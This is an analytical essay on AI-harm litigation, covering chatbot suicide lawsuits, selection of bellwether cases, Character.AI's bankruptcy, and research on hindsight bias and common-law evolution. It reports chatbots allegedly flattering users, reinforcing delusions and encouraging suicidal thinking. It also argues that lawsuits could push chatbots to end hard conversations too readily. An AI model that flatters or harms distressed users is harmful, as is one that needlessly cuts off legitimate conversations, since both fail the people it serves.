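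Tesla's decisions before and after this verdict fit the settlement models fairly well. Tesla had won two California trials over Autopilot in 2023 and settled other suits. It then turned down an offer to settle *Benavides* for $60 million, probably because it expected to win again or pay much less. After the verdict it settled several other crash cases, presumably because the loss had raised both sides' estimates of what a jury might award. Because those cases settled, we will never know whether another jury would have agreed with the one in *Benavides*.

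Juries returned two verdicts against social media companies within two days of each other in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had violated a state consumer-protection law by misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms, and set penalties of $375 million. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages, and assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility.

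The social media cases concern feeds and other features more than AI chatbots, but the legal argument is similar. To avoid Section 230, the plaintiffs blamed the design of the apps instead of other users' posts. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed negligence claims to continue but rejected product liability claims. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that she again refused to apply Section 230 in November 2025. Her rulings are not precedent for other courts, but they gave chatbot plaintiffs a tested way to describe a harmful conversation as a design problem.

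### Who chooses the cases

A small group of lawyers has brought a large share of the chatbot suits. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that also sues social media companies, filed *Garcia* together. By November 2025 they had six suits against Character.AI and seven against OpenAI, and in their petition they mention dozens of other potential claimants under investigation. Another firm, Edelson PC, represents the Raines. Jay Edelson also represents a woman who sued over an ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

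These lawyers are repeat players too. In an October press release, Tech Justice Law (2026) describes itself as a "strategic litigation and advocacy organization". A group with this aim has good reason to start with cases that will persuade a judge and hold the public's attention. If the first suit in a new field fails, it can make all the later ones harder. The early cases are therefore probably stronger and more shocking than a random sample of chatbot injuries would be.

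Chatbot suits also tend to have transcripts. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. His lawyers allege that the chatbot convinced Mathias that life was suffering, and say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

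A transcript cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot, though a long record of their changing mood may help. Families will find it harder to interest a lawyer if they cannot get into a dead relative's account or if the relative deleted the conversations. Deaths with complete logs are therefore more likely to become lawsuits than otherwise similar deaths without them.

Coordinating the cases then takes some control away from the families. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it. Judge Murphy granted it and paused all the cases until a trial judge was assigned. In August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four co-lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These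 lawyers will strongly influence which evidence and arguments come first.

The choice of which cases go to trial first adds another layer of selection. In a large group of similar suits, the judge usually sends a few "bellwether" cases to trial so that both sides can use the verdicts to value the rest. Kuhl chose three for the first social media trials, while the parallel federal proceeding alone contained thousands of claims, according to Crowell. If each side nominates its own best cases, the first verdicts will reflect the extremes more than the average. A defendant can also settle a risky bellwether before the jury hears it. Snap and TikTok settled with K.G.M. before her trial, so the jury judged only the two remaining defendants.

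Judges narrow the legal questions as well. In the federal social media litigation, the judge told plaintiffs to name five priority claims and the state whose law should govern each (*ECF 430 Order granting and denying in part*, 2024). They chose product liability and negligence claims under the laws of New York, Georgia and Oregon. This is a sensible way to manage thousands of suits, but the priority claims get a ruling years before the others, which may never get one.

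Random selection would remove the lawyers' influence, but the first trials could still miss some kinds of failure. If four of the 33 ChatGPT cases concerned medical advice and the judge drew three at random for trial, there would be a 67% chance that none of the three was a medical case. To cover different kinds of failure, the judge would have to group the cases by kind and pick from each group.

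### Changes that followed the suits

Companies have changed a good deal since the first suits, but most of the changes have more than one plausible cause.

| Change | When | Relation to lawsuits | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws an overly flattering update to GPT-4o | April 2025 | Before *Raine* | Complaints from users |
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | September 2025 | A month after *Raine* | Press coverage, a Senate hearing and a federal inquiry |
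| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | November 2025 | A year after *Garcia* | Questions from regulators and news reports |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | February 2026 | After many suits over the model | Newer models and few remaining users |
| Tesla stops marketing "Autopilot" in California | Early 2026 | Six months after *Benavides* | A state threat to suspend its sales licence |

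The lawsuits that blame GPT-4o may have given OpenAI more reason to remove the model a second time, but the company clearly had other reasons to retire an old model. It had first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and before the Raines sued. It brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days because so many of them complained.

The evidence that a lawsuit prompted a change is stronger for OpenAI's parental controls. OpenAI published a post about helping people in crisis on the day the Raines sued, and announced the controls a week later. The timing suggests that the case mattered, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI feared a verdict or the publicity. In August 2025, after Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, Meta said it would train them not to have such conversations or discuss self-harm with teenagers.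 The news story and pressure from senators seem to have been enough to prompt that change.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors is perhaps the most expensive of these changes, because teenagers were an important part of its audience. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the ban, not the lawsuits, but Garcia's suit was a main reason for those reports and questions. The suits probably sped up several of these changes, partly by putting private conversations on the public record. Internal company documents would be much better evidence of how large the effect was, but settlements usually keep them private.

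When a court orders a change, it is clearer that the lawsuit caused it. In the case of the alleged stalker, OpenAI suspended the man's account on April 8, 2026, and the woman sued the next day. A judge then ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs. The suit did not cause the suspension, but it prevented OpenAI from lifting it. The order protected one person from one user and set no general standard.

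### Which failures the new norms cover

Chatbots are increasingly expected to recognize a user in crisis, suggest professional help, avoid flattering users' delusions and treat children differently from adults. Because of the violence cases, companies may also be expected to report threats to the police. Few of these measures would help someone who was wrongly rejected by a hiring system or whose AI agent lost their money.

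The norms also fit the litigated cases imperfectly. Six of the eight people in the original ChatGPT petition were adults, so age limits and parental controls would not have protected them. The norms probably focus on children partly because a rule about age is easy to state and few people will object to it. Deciding when to interrupt a conversation with a troubled 48-year-old is harder, because adults are entitled to discuss painful subjects and may resent the intrusion.

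Lawsuits also show only one side of a precaution's effects. Someone whom a chatbot talks out of suicide has no reason to sue. Someone who gets worse after the chatbot gives them a hotline number and ends the conversation might have a reason, but would struggle to prove that a longer conversation would have helped. A company that responds only to lawsuits could therefore make its chatbot too quick to end difficult conversations.

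Suicide is a terrible harm that arguably deserves priority even if it makes up a tiny share of AI failures. The available figures support this. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups may overlap. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot.

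These estimates count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at the same rate, there would be about 72,000 such deaths among them each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it contributed to 1% of those deaths, that would be about 720 a year. American transport officials value preventing a death at about $13 million, so the annual loss would exceed $9 billion. Nobody knows the true share, and the chatbot may also prevent some deaths, but the possible loss is large enough to justify expensive precautions under the Hand formula.

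I would therefore not call the attention to self-harm a mistake.

The argument is weaker when it moves from that priority to particular precautions. The suits mostly concern long, intimate conversations with one unusually flattering model, and the measures that would have helped those users may not prevent the most deaths among everyone else.

### When the defendant runs out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had debts of more than $50 million and a baseline bid of $20 million from Disney. The company blamed high development costs, so the bankruptcy is not good evidence that lawsuits destroyed it.

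Bankruptcy can end a line of cases. The filing automatically pauses most private suits against the company. Injured people must then file claims in the bankruptcy, where lenders with collateral get paid first and everyone else shares what remains. The court can usually let a buyer take the business free of old claims, so the product may continue under an owner who owes its past victims nothing. With so little to win, few families or lawyers will pay for a trial and an appeal, so a case about Character.AI is less likely to resolve the legal questions that Conway left open in *Garcia*.

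The company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026). Even if none of the money went to lawyers and creditors shared $32 million in proportion to their claims, creditors owed a total of $50 million would receive only 64 cents on the dollar.

The sale also affects evidence. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened over users' private conversations. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether the company had a right to the data. Character.AI says that the accounts and data of under-18s will not go to the buyer. Deleting those users' conversations would protect their privacy but could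 destroy evidence a family needs for a later claim, unless the court orders someone to keep a copy.

Government suits to enforce safety or consumer-protection laws can usually continue during a bankruptcy, although the state cannot simply collect any money it wins. Families may also be able to sue Google, as Garcia did, but they would have to show that it was responsible for another company's chatbot.

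## Experiments on judging from a single case

A skewed set of cases need not lead to bad law, because a judge who knew how unusual the chatbot suits were could write a narrow rule for them and leave other failures for later. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), Schauer argued that judges often fail to allow for how unusual a case is because they focus too much on the case in front of them.

### The pull of the case at hand

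Lawyers traditionally regard deciding real disputes as a strength of the common law, because a judge who can see how a rule affects actual people should write a better rule than someone speculating about them. Schauer objects that a rule covers many future cases. To write a good rule, the judge has to estimate what those cases will look like, and the case in the courtroom may be a poor guide.

Schauer takes his reasons from psychology. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone buying insurance a week after a hurricane will overestimate the chance of another in the next ten years. People also tend to stay too close to the first number or example they encounter (anchoring). Schauer thinks the duty to decide makes this worse because a demanding task narrows attention, just as pilots busy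 with their controls can fail to see another plane.

In *The Trouble with Cases*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010) point out that courts would have this problem even if their cases were drawn at random, because they would still be generalizing from one case. Selection makes the problem worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that one failure in ten is unusual enough to need a different rule from the rest. A court that drew one failure at random would get an unusual one 10% of the time, but if unusual failures were ten times as likely as the others to reach an appeals court, that court would get one 53% of the time. If it always treated its case as typical, then more than half the time it would write a rule that was wrong for most failures.

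Their main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*. In 1960 the newspaper printed an advertisement by civil rights leaders that criticized the treatment of protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. It contained small mistakes, such as naming the wrong song that students had sung. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel, though the advertisement did not name him. An Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, only about 394 copies of the paper had circulated in the state. (Schauer and Zeckhauser put the figure at 43.)

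In 1964 the Court ruled for the newspaper. It held that a public official cannot win a libel suit over official conduct without convincing proof that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Schauer and Zeckhauser think the rule would almost certainly have been different if the case had been more ordinary, such as a newspaper accusing a local official of financial wrongdoing. They do not say the rule is bad. Schauer adds that no other country adopted it in the following forty years.

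This is plausible but hard to check, because we can't observe how the Court would have ruled in 1964 with a different plaintiff. The justices also knew about more than one case. In a separate opinion, Hugo Black counted eleven libel suits by Alabama officials pending against the *Times*. But those suits came from the same conflict, so the Court would not have learned much from them about ordinary libel. Schauer and Zeckhauser admit the irony of using possibly unrepresentative examples to show that examples can be unrepresentative.

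Schauer and Zeckhauser think companies make the same mistake. After a jury found McDonald's liable for burns from very hot coffee, other restaurants heard about the verdict. They were much less likely to hear about suits that were dismissed or settled for small sums, and nobody reports on the billions of cups that hurt no one. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that coffee got cooler across America, but they offer no measurements.

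### A precaution judged before and after a flood

By the time a court judges whether a defendant should have taken a precaution, someone has been hurt. Psychologists have found that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, an error called hindsight bias. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested how this bias affects judgments of negligence.

In one experiment, 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city had to decide whether to pay an operator during the winter, when no boats used the river. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. Under the Hand formula, the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a preventable flood was more than 10% a year.

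One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood. The other two heard nearly identical evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator, a barge had jammed under the bridge, and the resulting flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told both trial groups to consider only what the city could have known when it decided. One of these groups was also warned about hindsight and told to imagine other ways events could have turned out.

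| Group | Students | Thought the precaution was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Planning meeting | 25 | 24% |
| Trial | 26 | 58% |
| Trial with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56% |

More than half of the students in the trial group found the city negligent for a choice that three quarters of the planning group would have made. The warning made no measurable difference. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in experiments where similar warnings worked, people had to list reasons why other outcomes were possible, not just think about those outcomes.

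The gap does not show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate a danger that has never caused harm. In this case, though, the records seem to support the planners' view. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years (about 8%) and had never risen as high as the bridge.

It can also be rational to change one's estimate after an accident. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that an outcome can be evidence about the quality of the earlier decision, and that courts treat such evidence inconsistently. Someone who thinks the annual risk of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15% has an average estimate of 10%. A flood in the first winter makes the higher figure three times as likely as the lower one and raises the average to 12.5%. With the threshold at 10%, even this modest change could alter many verdicts. Negligence law still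 judges the city by what it knew or should have known beforehand, so a juror who applies the new estimate holds the city to too high a standard.

The students decided alone, and the trial groups received no instructions on the burden of proof. A trial may also lead people to think about blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it would be in court.

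### Tests on judges

Judges have training and experience that students lack. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges, who mostly handle the earlier stages of cases. The judges read about a trial court that had dismissed a prisoner's lawsuit and ordered him to get permission before suing again. The researchers told each judge one of three outcomes of the prisoner's appeal, then asked which outcome had been most likely.

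| Outcome of the appeal | Chosen by judges told it had happened | Chosen by the two other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Court upheld the penalty | 82% | 40% and 28% |
| Court cancelled the penalty | 52% | 21% and 11% |
| Court asked for a lighter penalty | 39% | 7% and 20% |

The percentages in the middle column add up to 172. They would add up to about 100 if knowing the outcome had made no difference.

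Another question concerned a barrel that fell from a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers secured one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel had a 90% chance of breaking loose, and a properly secured one had a 1% chance. Out of 100,000 barrels, 100 would be carelessly secured and 90 of those would fall, as would 999 of the other 99,900. Carelessly secured barrels would therefore account for 90 of the 1,089 falls, or about 8%. Roughly 40% of the judges chose the correct range for the probability of carelessness, 0 to 25%, but about as many put it above 75%.

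The judges had figures for all the barrels, including those that never fell, but many still relied on their impression of the accident. They did better than doctors, though. Fewer than 20% of doctors had solved a nearly identical medical problem.

Actual courts have made the same mistake. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) describes it in *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets courts infer negligence from certain accidents. Under the traditional version, courts asked whether negligence would probably cause such an accident and ignored how rare negligence was. The error lasted more than a century, until the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of the law, corrected it. This is stronger evidence than *Sullivan* that an error of intuition can become a judge-made rule, because the flaw is mathematical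 rather than a matter of opinion.

Judges resisted hindsight when they ruled on police searches. American police generally need probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, before they search a car. In one experiment, an officer outside a rock concert smelled what he thought was burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. Of the judges told that he had asked for a warrant, 24% said they would grant it. Other judges learned that he had searched without one and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that day. Of these, 28% ruled that he had had probable cause, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

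Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, confirmed this in three experiments with 900 state and federal judges. Knowing what a search had found distorted the judges' sense of how predictable the find was, but not their rulings. This resistance to hindsight may not be general. Marshall, Brank and Groscup (2024), in *Search and Reflect*, found that participants were more likely to accept that there was probable cause once they knew the outcome.

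The researchers who tested the judges suspect that the detailed rules about searches made the judges reason more carefully. Negligence law has fewer such rules. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment with 84 German judges in which knowing that harm had occurred did bias judgments of negligence. Earlier evidence on judges was mixed, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi had found little hindsight bias among judges at a law and economics conference. If detailed rules do protect against hindsight bias, the first AI negligence cases will have the least protection, because so few such rules exist for AI developers.

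### Companies that compared lives with costs

Viscusi also tested how jurors react when a company has made the Hand formula's comparison itself. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), he gave nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service descriptions of a car maker that had decided against a safer design. They were more willing to punish the company if it had compared the cost of the change with the lives it would save. Awards tended to be larger when the company had put a higher value on each life, perhaps because participants anchored on the higher figure.

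A company that knew of this finding might stop putting such comparisons in writing. This would discourage AI developers from doing risk assessments before release, and such assessments are among the best ways to find a failure before it hurts anyone.

Improving a product after an accident can carry a similar risk. American courts generally do not admit such improvements as evidence of negligence, partly so that companies will not be afraid to make them. Rachlinski and Wistrich report an experiment in which judges in a product liability case took a later safety measure into account even after learning that it was inadmissible.

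Cost comparisons may cause anger because the victim at trial is a particular person, while the savings are spread over thousands of customers. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 for completing a survey and invited them to donate some of it to a hunger charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about millions of hungry people.

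This result has not held up well. A later review of similar research found only a very small average effect, and Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) found none when they repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people. Donating to charity is also very different from deciding who was at fault. Viscusi's experiment is therefore better evidence about juries than the research on identified victims that might explain its result.

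### From a verdict to a rule

None of these experiments directly tested Schauer's claim, because none asked people to write a rule for later cases after seeing a single case. *Heart versus Head* (2015), by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, comes closer. Judges had to decide whether a man who pasted a false visa into a genuine passport had committed forgery. Some read that he wanted to earn money to treat his sick daughter, and others that he was working for a drug cartel. His motive should not have affected what the law meant by forgery, but more judges called it forgery when he worked for the cartel. If an appeals court made the same mistake, its interpretation would apply to later defendants, whatever their motive.

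A shocking case may also make later ones seem less serious, which the availability argument does not predict. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a study of real criminal sentences in Pennsylvania. Judges who had recently sentenced people for very serious crimes gave 25% shorter sentences for less serious crimes than judges who had not. The later crimes apparently seemed mild by comparison. Similarly, a judge who has spent months on chatbot suicides might take a large financial loss less seriously than it deserves.

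In most of the experiments, people worked alone for an hour or less on a short description, and nothing depended on their answers. Appeals courts usually decide in panels of three or more judges, who can consult written arguments and earlier decisions, and a higher court can sometimes reverse their ruling. These safeguards should catch some errors, but they may not correct a mistaken picture of future cases, because most of the information comes from parties who want to win the current one. Schauer and Zeckhauser add that appeals courts have no staff to investigate how common a problem is.

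Arlen and Talley (2008), in *Experimental Law and Economics*, argue that an experiment's validity depends on its purpose and the theory of behaviour behind it. The flood experiment is good evidence that individuals judge a precaution differently once they know the outcome, but much weaker evidence of how a panel of judges drafts a precedent. Rachlinski and Wistrich warn that researchers have probably looked too hard for judges' failings, and that nobody can estimate what share of real cases such errors affect.

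None of the experiments involved an AI system. Hindsight bias could be especially strong in a chatbot case, because jurors will read the whole transcript knowing that the user died. An ambiguous remark from months earlier may then look like an obvious warning. The transcript could also help the developer by showing how many similar remarks were not followed by harm.

### When a case is better than a description

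Rachlinski has also compared courts, which build law one dispute at a time, with legislatures, which start from a general description of a problem, and he concludes that each approach has strengths and weaknesses. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply to Schauer, Emily Sherwin accepts that deciding a dispute can distort a rule but suggests that his overall judgment of the common law may be too harsh.

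Making a problem concrete does not always help people reason about it. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that 90% of judges failed a well-known logic puzzle about numbered and lettered cards. When the researchers rewrote the puzzle as a dispute over documents in a lawsuit, the judges did only slightly better.

A case is most useful when it contradicts an assumption everyone has made. For example, a legislator might reasonably assume that a chatbot is safe enough if it gives a helpline number to anyone who mentions suicide. A single transcript in which a user receives the number dozens of times and keeps planning would show that this can fail, and perhaps why, but not how often it fails or how many other users called the number and got help.

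## Does the common law correct a biased sample?

A bad rule from one unusual case does little lasting harm if later cases correct it. Since the 1970s, some economists have argued that this correction tends to happen without anyone planning it, because bad rules give people more reason to go to court than good rules do. The argument is fairly strong for rules that come up often, but much weaker for failures that rarely lead to a lawsuit.

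### Why people might challenge bad rules more often

Richard Posner proposed in 1973 that judge-made law tends toward efficiency, which for accidents means keeping the combined cost of injuries and precautions as low as possible. His explanation was largely that judges want that result. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest separately explained how the law could become efficient even if judges don't care about efficiency.

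Rubin's version concerns parties who expect to have the same dispute again. In an invented example, one company's drones keep hitting another company's power lines. The drone company could prevent the collisions by buying $1 million of sensors, and the power company could prevent them by moving its lines for $3 million. Either precaution costs less than the collisions. An efficient rule would hold the drone company liable, so that it would buy the sensors. But suppose an early court ruled that the drone company is not liable, so the power company has to protect itself.

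After the next collision, the two companies could settle that one claim, but the rule would stay in place. If the power company goes to court with a 50% chance of changing the rule, it can expect to gain an average of $1.5 million in future savings, while the drone company can expect to lose an average of $500,000. The drone company will not pay close to $1.5 million to avoid court, so the two companies will litigate unless legal costs are very high.

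Under the efficient rule, the drone company is the one that wants a change. A challenge would gain it an average of $500,000 and cost the power company $1.5 million, so the power company can pay it to drop the case. The good rule survives because nobody asks a court to reconsider it. (Two large companies could also avoid the whole problem by signing a contract about who buys what. Rubin's argument matters most when the parties can't easily do that.)

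Priest's version works even if no one thinks about future disputes. A bad rule puts the burden of precaution on the wrong people, so accidents are more frequent or more expensive. This produces more disputes over larger sums, which are also more likely to go to trial. *Common Law and Statute Law* (Rubin, 1982) describes the process as a kind of evolution, in which inefficient rules are more likely than efficient ones to end up in court and be overturned.

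A numerical example shows how powerful this could be. Imagine 100 areas of law, each with either a good rule or a bad one. Every year, people challenge 20% of the bad rules and 5% of the good ones. The judges have no idea which rules are better and decide each challenge by tossing a coin. Each year, therefore, 10% of the bad rules become good and 2.5% of the good rules become bad. If all 100 rules are bad at the start, the number of good ones grows like this:

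| Years | Good rules out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 39 |
| 10 | 59 |
| 20 | 74 |
| Long run | 80 |

If people challenged good and bad rules equally often, the long-run figure would be 50. The improvement from 50 to 80 comes entirely from the choices of the people who sue.

Even if judges pick the bad rule 60% of the time, which is slightly worse than flipping a coin, 73 of the 100 rules will still be good in the long run. That figure would fall to 50 only if they picked the bad rule 80% of the time. So even if judges overreact to shocking cases, as some of the experiments suggest, selection by litigants could more than make up for it.

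### Rules that keep changing and rules that never do

In the example, 20 rules are still bad in the long run, but not always the same 20, because each year courts turn about two bad rules into good ones and about two good rules into bad ones. *Can Litigation Improve the Law without the Help of Judges* (Cooter and Kornhauser, 1980) analysed a more general model and found that selective litigation can raise the proportion of good rules but generally leaves a mixture of good and bad rules that never settles. The main exception is when nobody ever challenges a good rule, because then the law can only improve.

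The speed of improvement depends on how many people sue. In the earlier example of a skewed docket, victims sued over 20% of type A losses but only 1% of type B losses. Suppose people also challenge type B rules 20 times less often, so that each year they challenge 1% of the bad type B rules and 0.25% of the good ones. The long-run share of good rules is still 80%. But after ten years, only 5% of type B rules would be good, compared with 59% of type A rules. Type A gets halfway to its long-run level in about five years, and type B takes about 110.

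The process that Rubin and Priest describe can improve the rules on failures that people sue over. It does not bring other kinds of failure to court, so the law on those never improves.

It also responds only to costs that fall on potential litigants. In Rubin's version, both sides need an interest in future disputes. Suppose the drones hit the roofs of thousands of different houses instead of one company's power lines. Each householder expects to be hit at most once, so gains nothing from a better future rule. The drone company still cares about future disputes, so it will fight for a rule that favours it, whether or not that rule is efficient. The drone company is Galanter's repeat player, and most suits by an individual against an AI developer have this pattern. Lawyers with many similar clients restore some of the balance, but only for the kinds of harm they take on.

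A steady trend in the case law may reflect the drift toward the better-informed side that Hylton describes, rather than a correction of the bias.

### Companies that obey and companies that give up

In 1930 the law professor Karl Llewellyn wrote that litigated cases bear the same relation to ordinary disputes "as does homicidal mania, or sleeping sickness, to our normal life." Gillian Hadfield made a related criticism of Rubin and Priest in 1992. Under any legal rule, some people comply, some stop the activity altogether, and some carry on without complying. Courts mostly hear about the last group and a few doubtful cases, so even a judge who wants an efficient rule learns little about its effects on people who comply or stop the activity.

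Suppose a court has decided that companies offering medical chatbots must have a nurse review risky conversations. The review prevents an average of $300,000 of harm a year at each company. In the invented figures below, the cost of compliance varies.

| Response to the rule | Companies | Yearly cost of compliance for each | Likely to be in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire the nurse | 70 | $100,000 | No |
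| Withdraw the chatbot | 20 | $400,000 | No |
| Ignore the rule | 10 | $600,000 | Yes |

The judge who hears the next few suits will see companies for which the nurse costs twice as much as the harm. Abolishing the requirement would lose a net benefit of $14 million a year at the 70 companies that were complying, but it would look sensible from these cases. The judge could also make the opposite error. If the ten defendants were merely careless and could have complied for $50,000, the judge might think the rule was cheap for everyone and never learn about the 20 chatbots that disappeared.

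Schauer and Zeckhauser use Hadfield's point to argue that courts see a less representative range of behaviour than they realize. This isn't inevitable, though. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court heard about four other tows that had taken shelter from the storm, so it knew something about the more careful part of the trade. A company accused of negligence has a strong incentive to show that its competitors behave the same way, and the plaintiff has a strong incentive to find one that behaves better. The companies that gave up are harder to find, and neither side in an injury suit has much reason to look for them.

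More recent theory focuses more on judges. In Hadfield's (2006) model, from *The Quality of Law*, a legal system's ability to adapt depends on its judges' incentives. For example, a judge under pressure to clear a backlog would have little time to consider how a ruling affects companies that aren't in court.

### Replacing a rule or adding to it

A court that dislikes a precedent can overrule it, which means replacing it, or distinguish it, which means keeping it but holding that a new kind of case needs a different result. These two methods affect the law very differently.

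*Overruling and the instability of law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models how judges overrule precedent, using dog bites as the example. The legal rule sets how aggressive a dog must be before its owner is liable for leaving it off the leash. Some judges favour owners, some favour victims, and some are neutral. Changing a precedent takes effort, so judges do it only when the existing rule is far from the one they prefer.

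Litigants in the model know whether the current appeals court favours owners or victims. An owner who loses at trial will appeal if the court favours owners, whether or not the existing rule is good. Victims do the same when new judges favour them. Litigants therefore challenge good rules as often as bad ones, and the advantage that Rubin and Priest expected disappears. In the example of 100 areas of law, equal rates of challenge would leave only half the rules good.

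Gennaioli and Shleifer also answer each version of the argument. In Rubin's version, litigants spend money to get a better rule for the future, but they have less reason to do so if another court may soon reverse it. Priest's version depends on bad rules raising the stakes, but a strongly biased court that can set damages may also raise them, which would attract suits to the courts most likely to make the law worse.

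Making large changes harder does not solve the problem. If judges move the rule only part of the way toward the one they want, the law varies less, but it still varies around the average judge's preference, which need not be the efficient rule. The law does improve if neutral judges are more willing than biased ones to overrule precedent and judges' views are not too far apart.

This reply to Rubin and Priest is strongest for the US Supreme Court, where litigants know who the nine justices are. Federal appeals courts usually assign three judges to a case and reveal their names only after the appeal is well under way, so litigants there have less opportunity to time a case according to who will decide it.

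Courts distinguish precedents much more often than they overrule them, and *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about distinguishing. In a simple example, each dog has a score from 0 to 1 for aggressiveness, and each place has a score from 0 to 1 for crowding. All combinations are equally common, and an owner should use a leash whenever the two scores add up to at least 1. The first case to reach an appeals court raises only the dog's aggressiveness, so the court holds owners liable if the dog scores above 0.5. This rule gives the wrong answer for a calm dog in a playground and a fierce dog in an empty forest.

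Later, someone appeals a case in which the location matters. The court has to respect the first rule but can add to it. A neutral court would now hold the owner of a calmer dog liable only in places that score above 0.75, and the owner of a fiercer dog liable in any place that scores above 0.25. The table applies Gennaioli and Shleifer's formulas to 10,000 situations.

| Rule | Owner wrongly excused | Owner wrongly liable | All errors |
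|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness only | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Neutral judge adds location | 625 | 625 | 1,250 |
| Judge who leans toward owners adds location | 1,406 | 156 | 1,562 |
| Judge who cares only about owners adds location | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |

The judge in the third row thinks that wrongly blaming an owner is three times as bad as wrongly excusing one. That judge shifts most of the remaining errors onto victims, but the total still falls by more than a third, because the rule now uses more information. Gennaioli and Shleifer prove that distinguishing improves the law on average if it takes little effort, even when many judges are extremely biased. They call this the Cardozo Theorem, after Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that the eccentricities of judges balance one another.

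The law improves only on average, and some sequences of judges make it worse. It reaches the best possible rule only if every judge is neutral, distinguishing takes little effort, and the two kinds of error are equally harmful. The result also assumes that biased judges dislike all errors, though not equally. A judge who did not mind mistakes in favour of owners could use location as an excuse to abolish liability, which would raise the number of errors to 5,000.

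Even so, this is probably the best reason to expect courts to recover from an unrepresentative first case. The first dog-bite case does not need to be typical, because later cases can add the factors it left out. But judges in the model can add a factor only when a dispute raises it. If people bitten in crowded places never sued, location might never become part of the rule. The common law gets more precise when courts hear cases that differ from one another, and a skewed docket contains too many similar ones.

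### Thirty-five years of building disputes

For a long time this debate was almost entirely theoretical. Posner himself helped carry out the best-known test. For *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010), Niblett, Posner and Shleifer read 461 decisions by American state appeals courts from 1970 to 2005 involving the economic loss rule in construction disputes. In such disputes, the rule stops a homeowner whose builder fits leaky windows from suing in tort for the cost of refitting them, unless the rain also ruins something else, such as the furniture.

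Construction makes a good test because it is a stable industry that works much the same way in every state. Niblett and colleagues saw no significant change in its technology over the period. In all but 11 of the cases, the two sides had a contract or could have had one, which is where the economic case for the rule is strongest. They also read the rule directly from each opinion instead of inferring it from who won, so the tendency of close cases to reach court was less of a problem.

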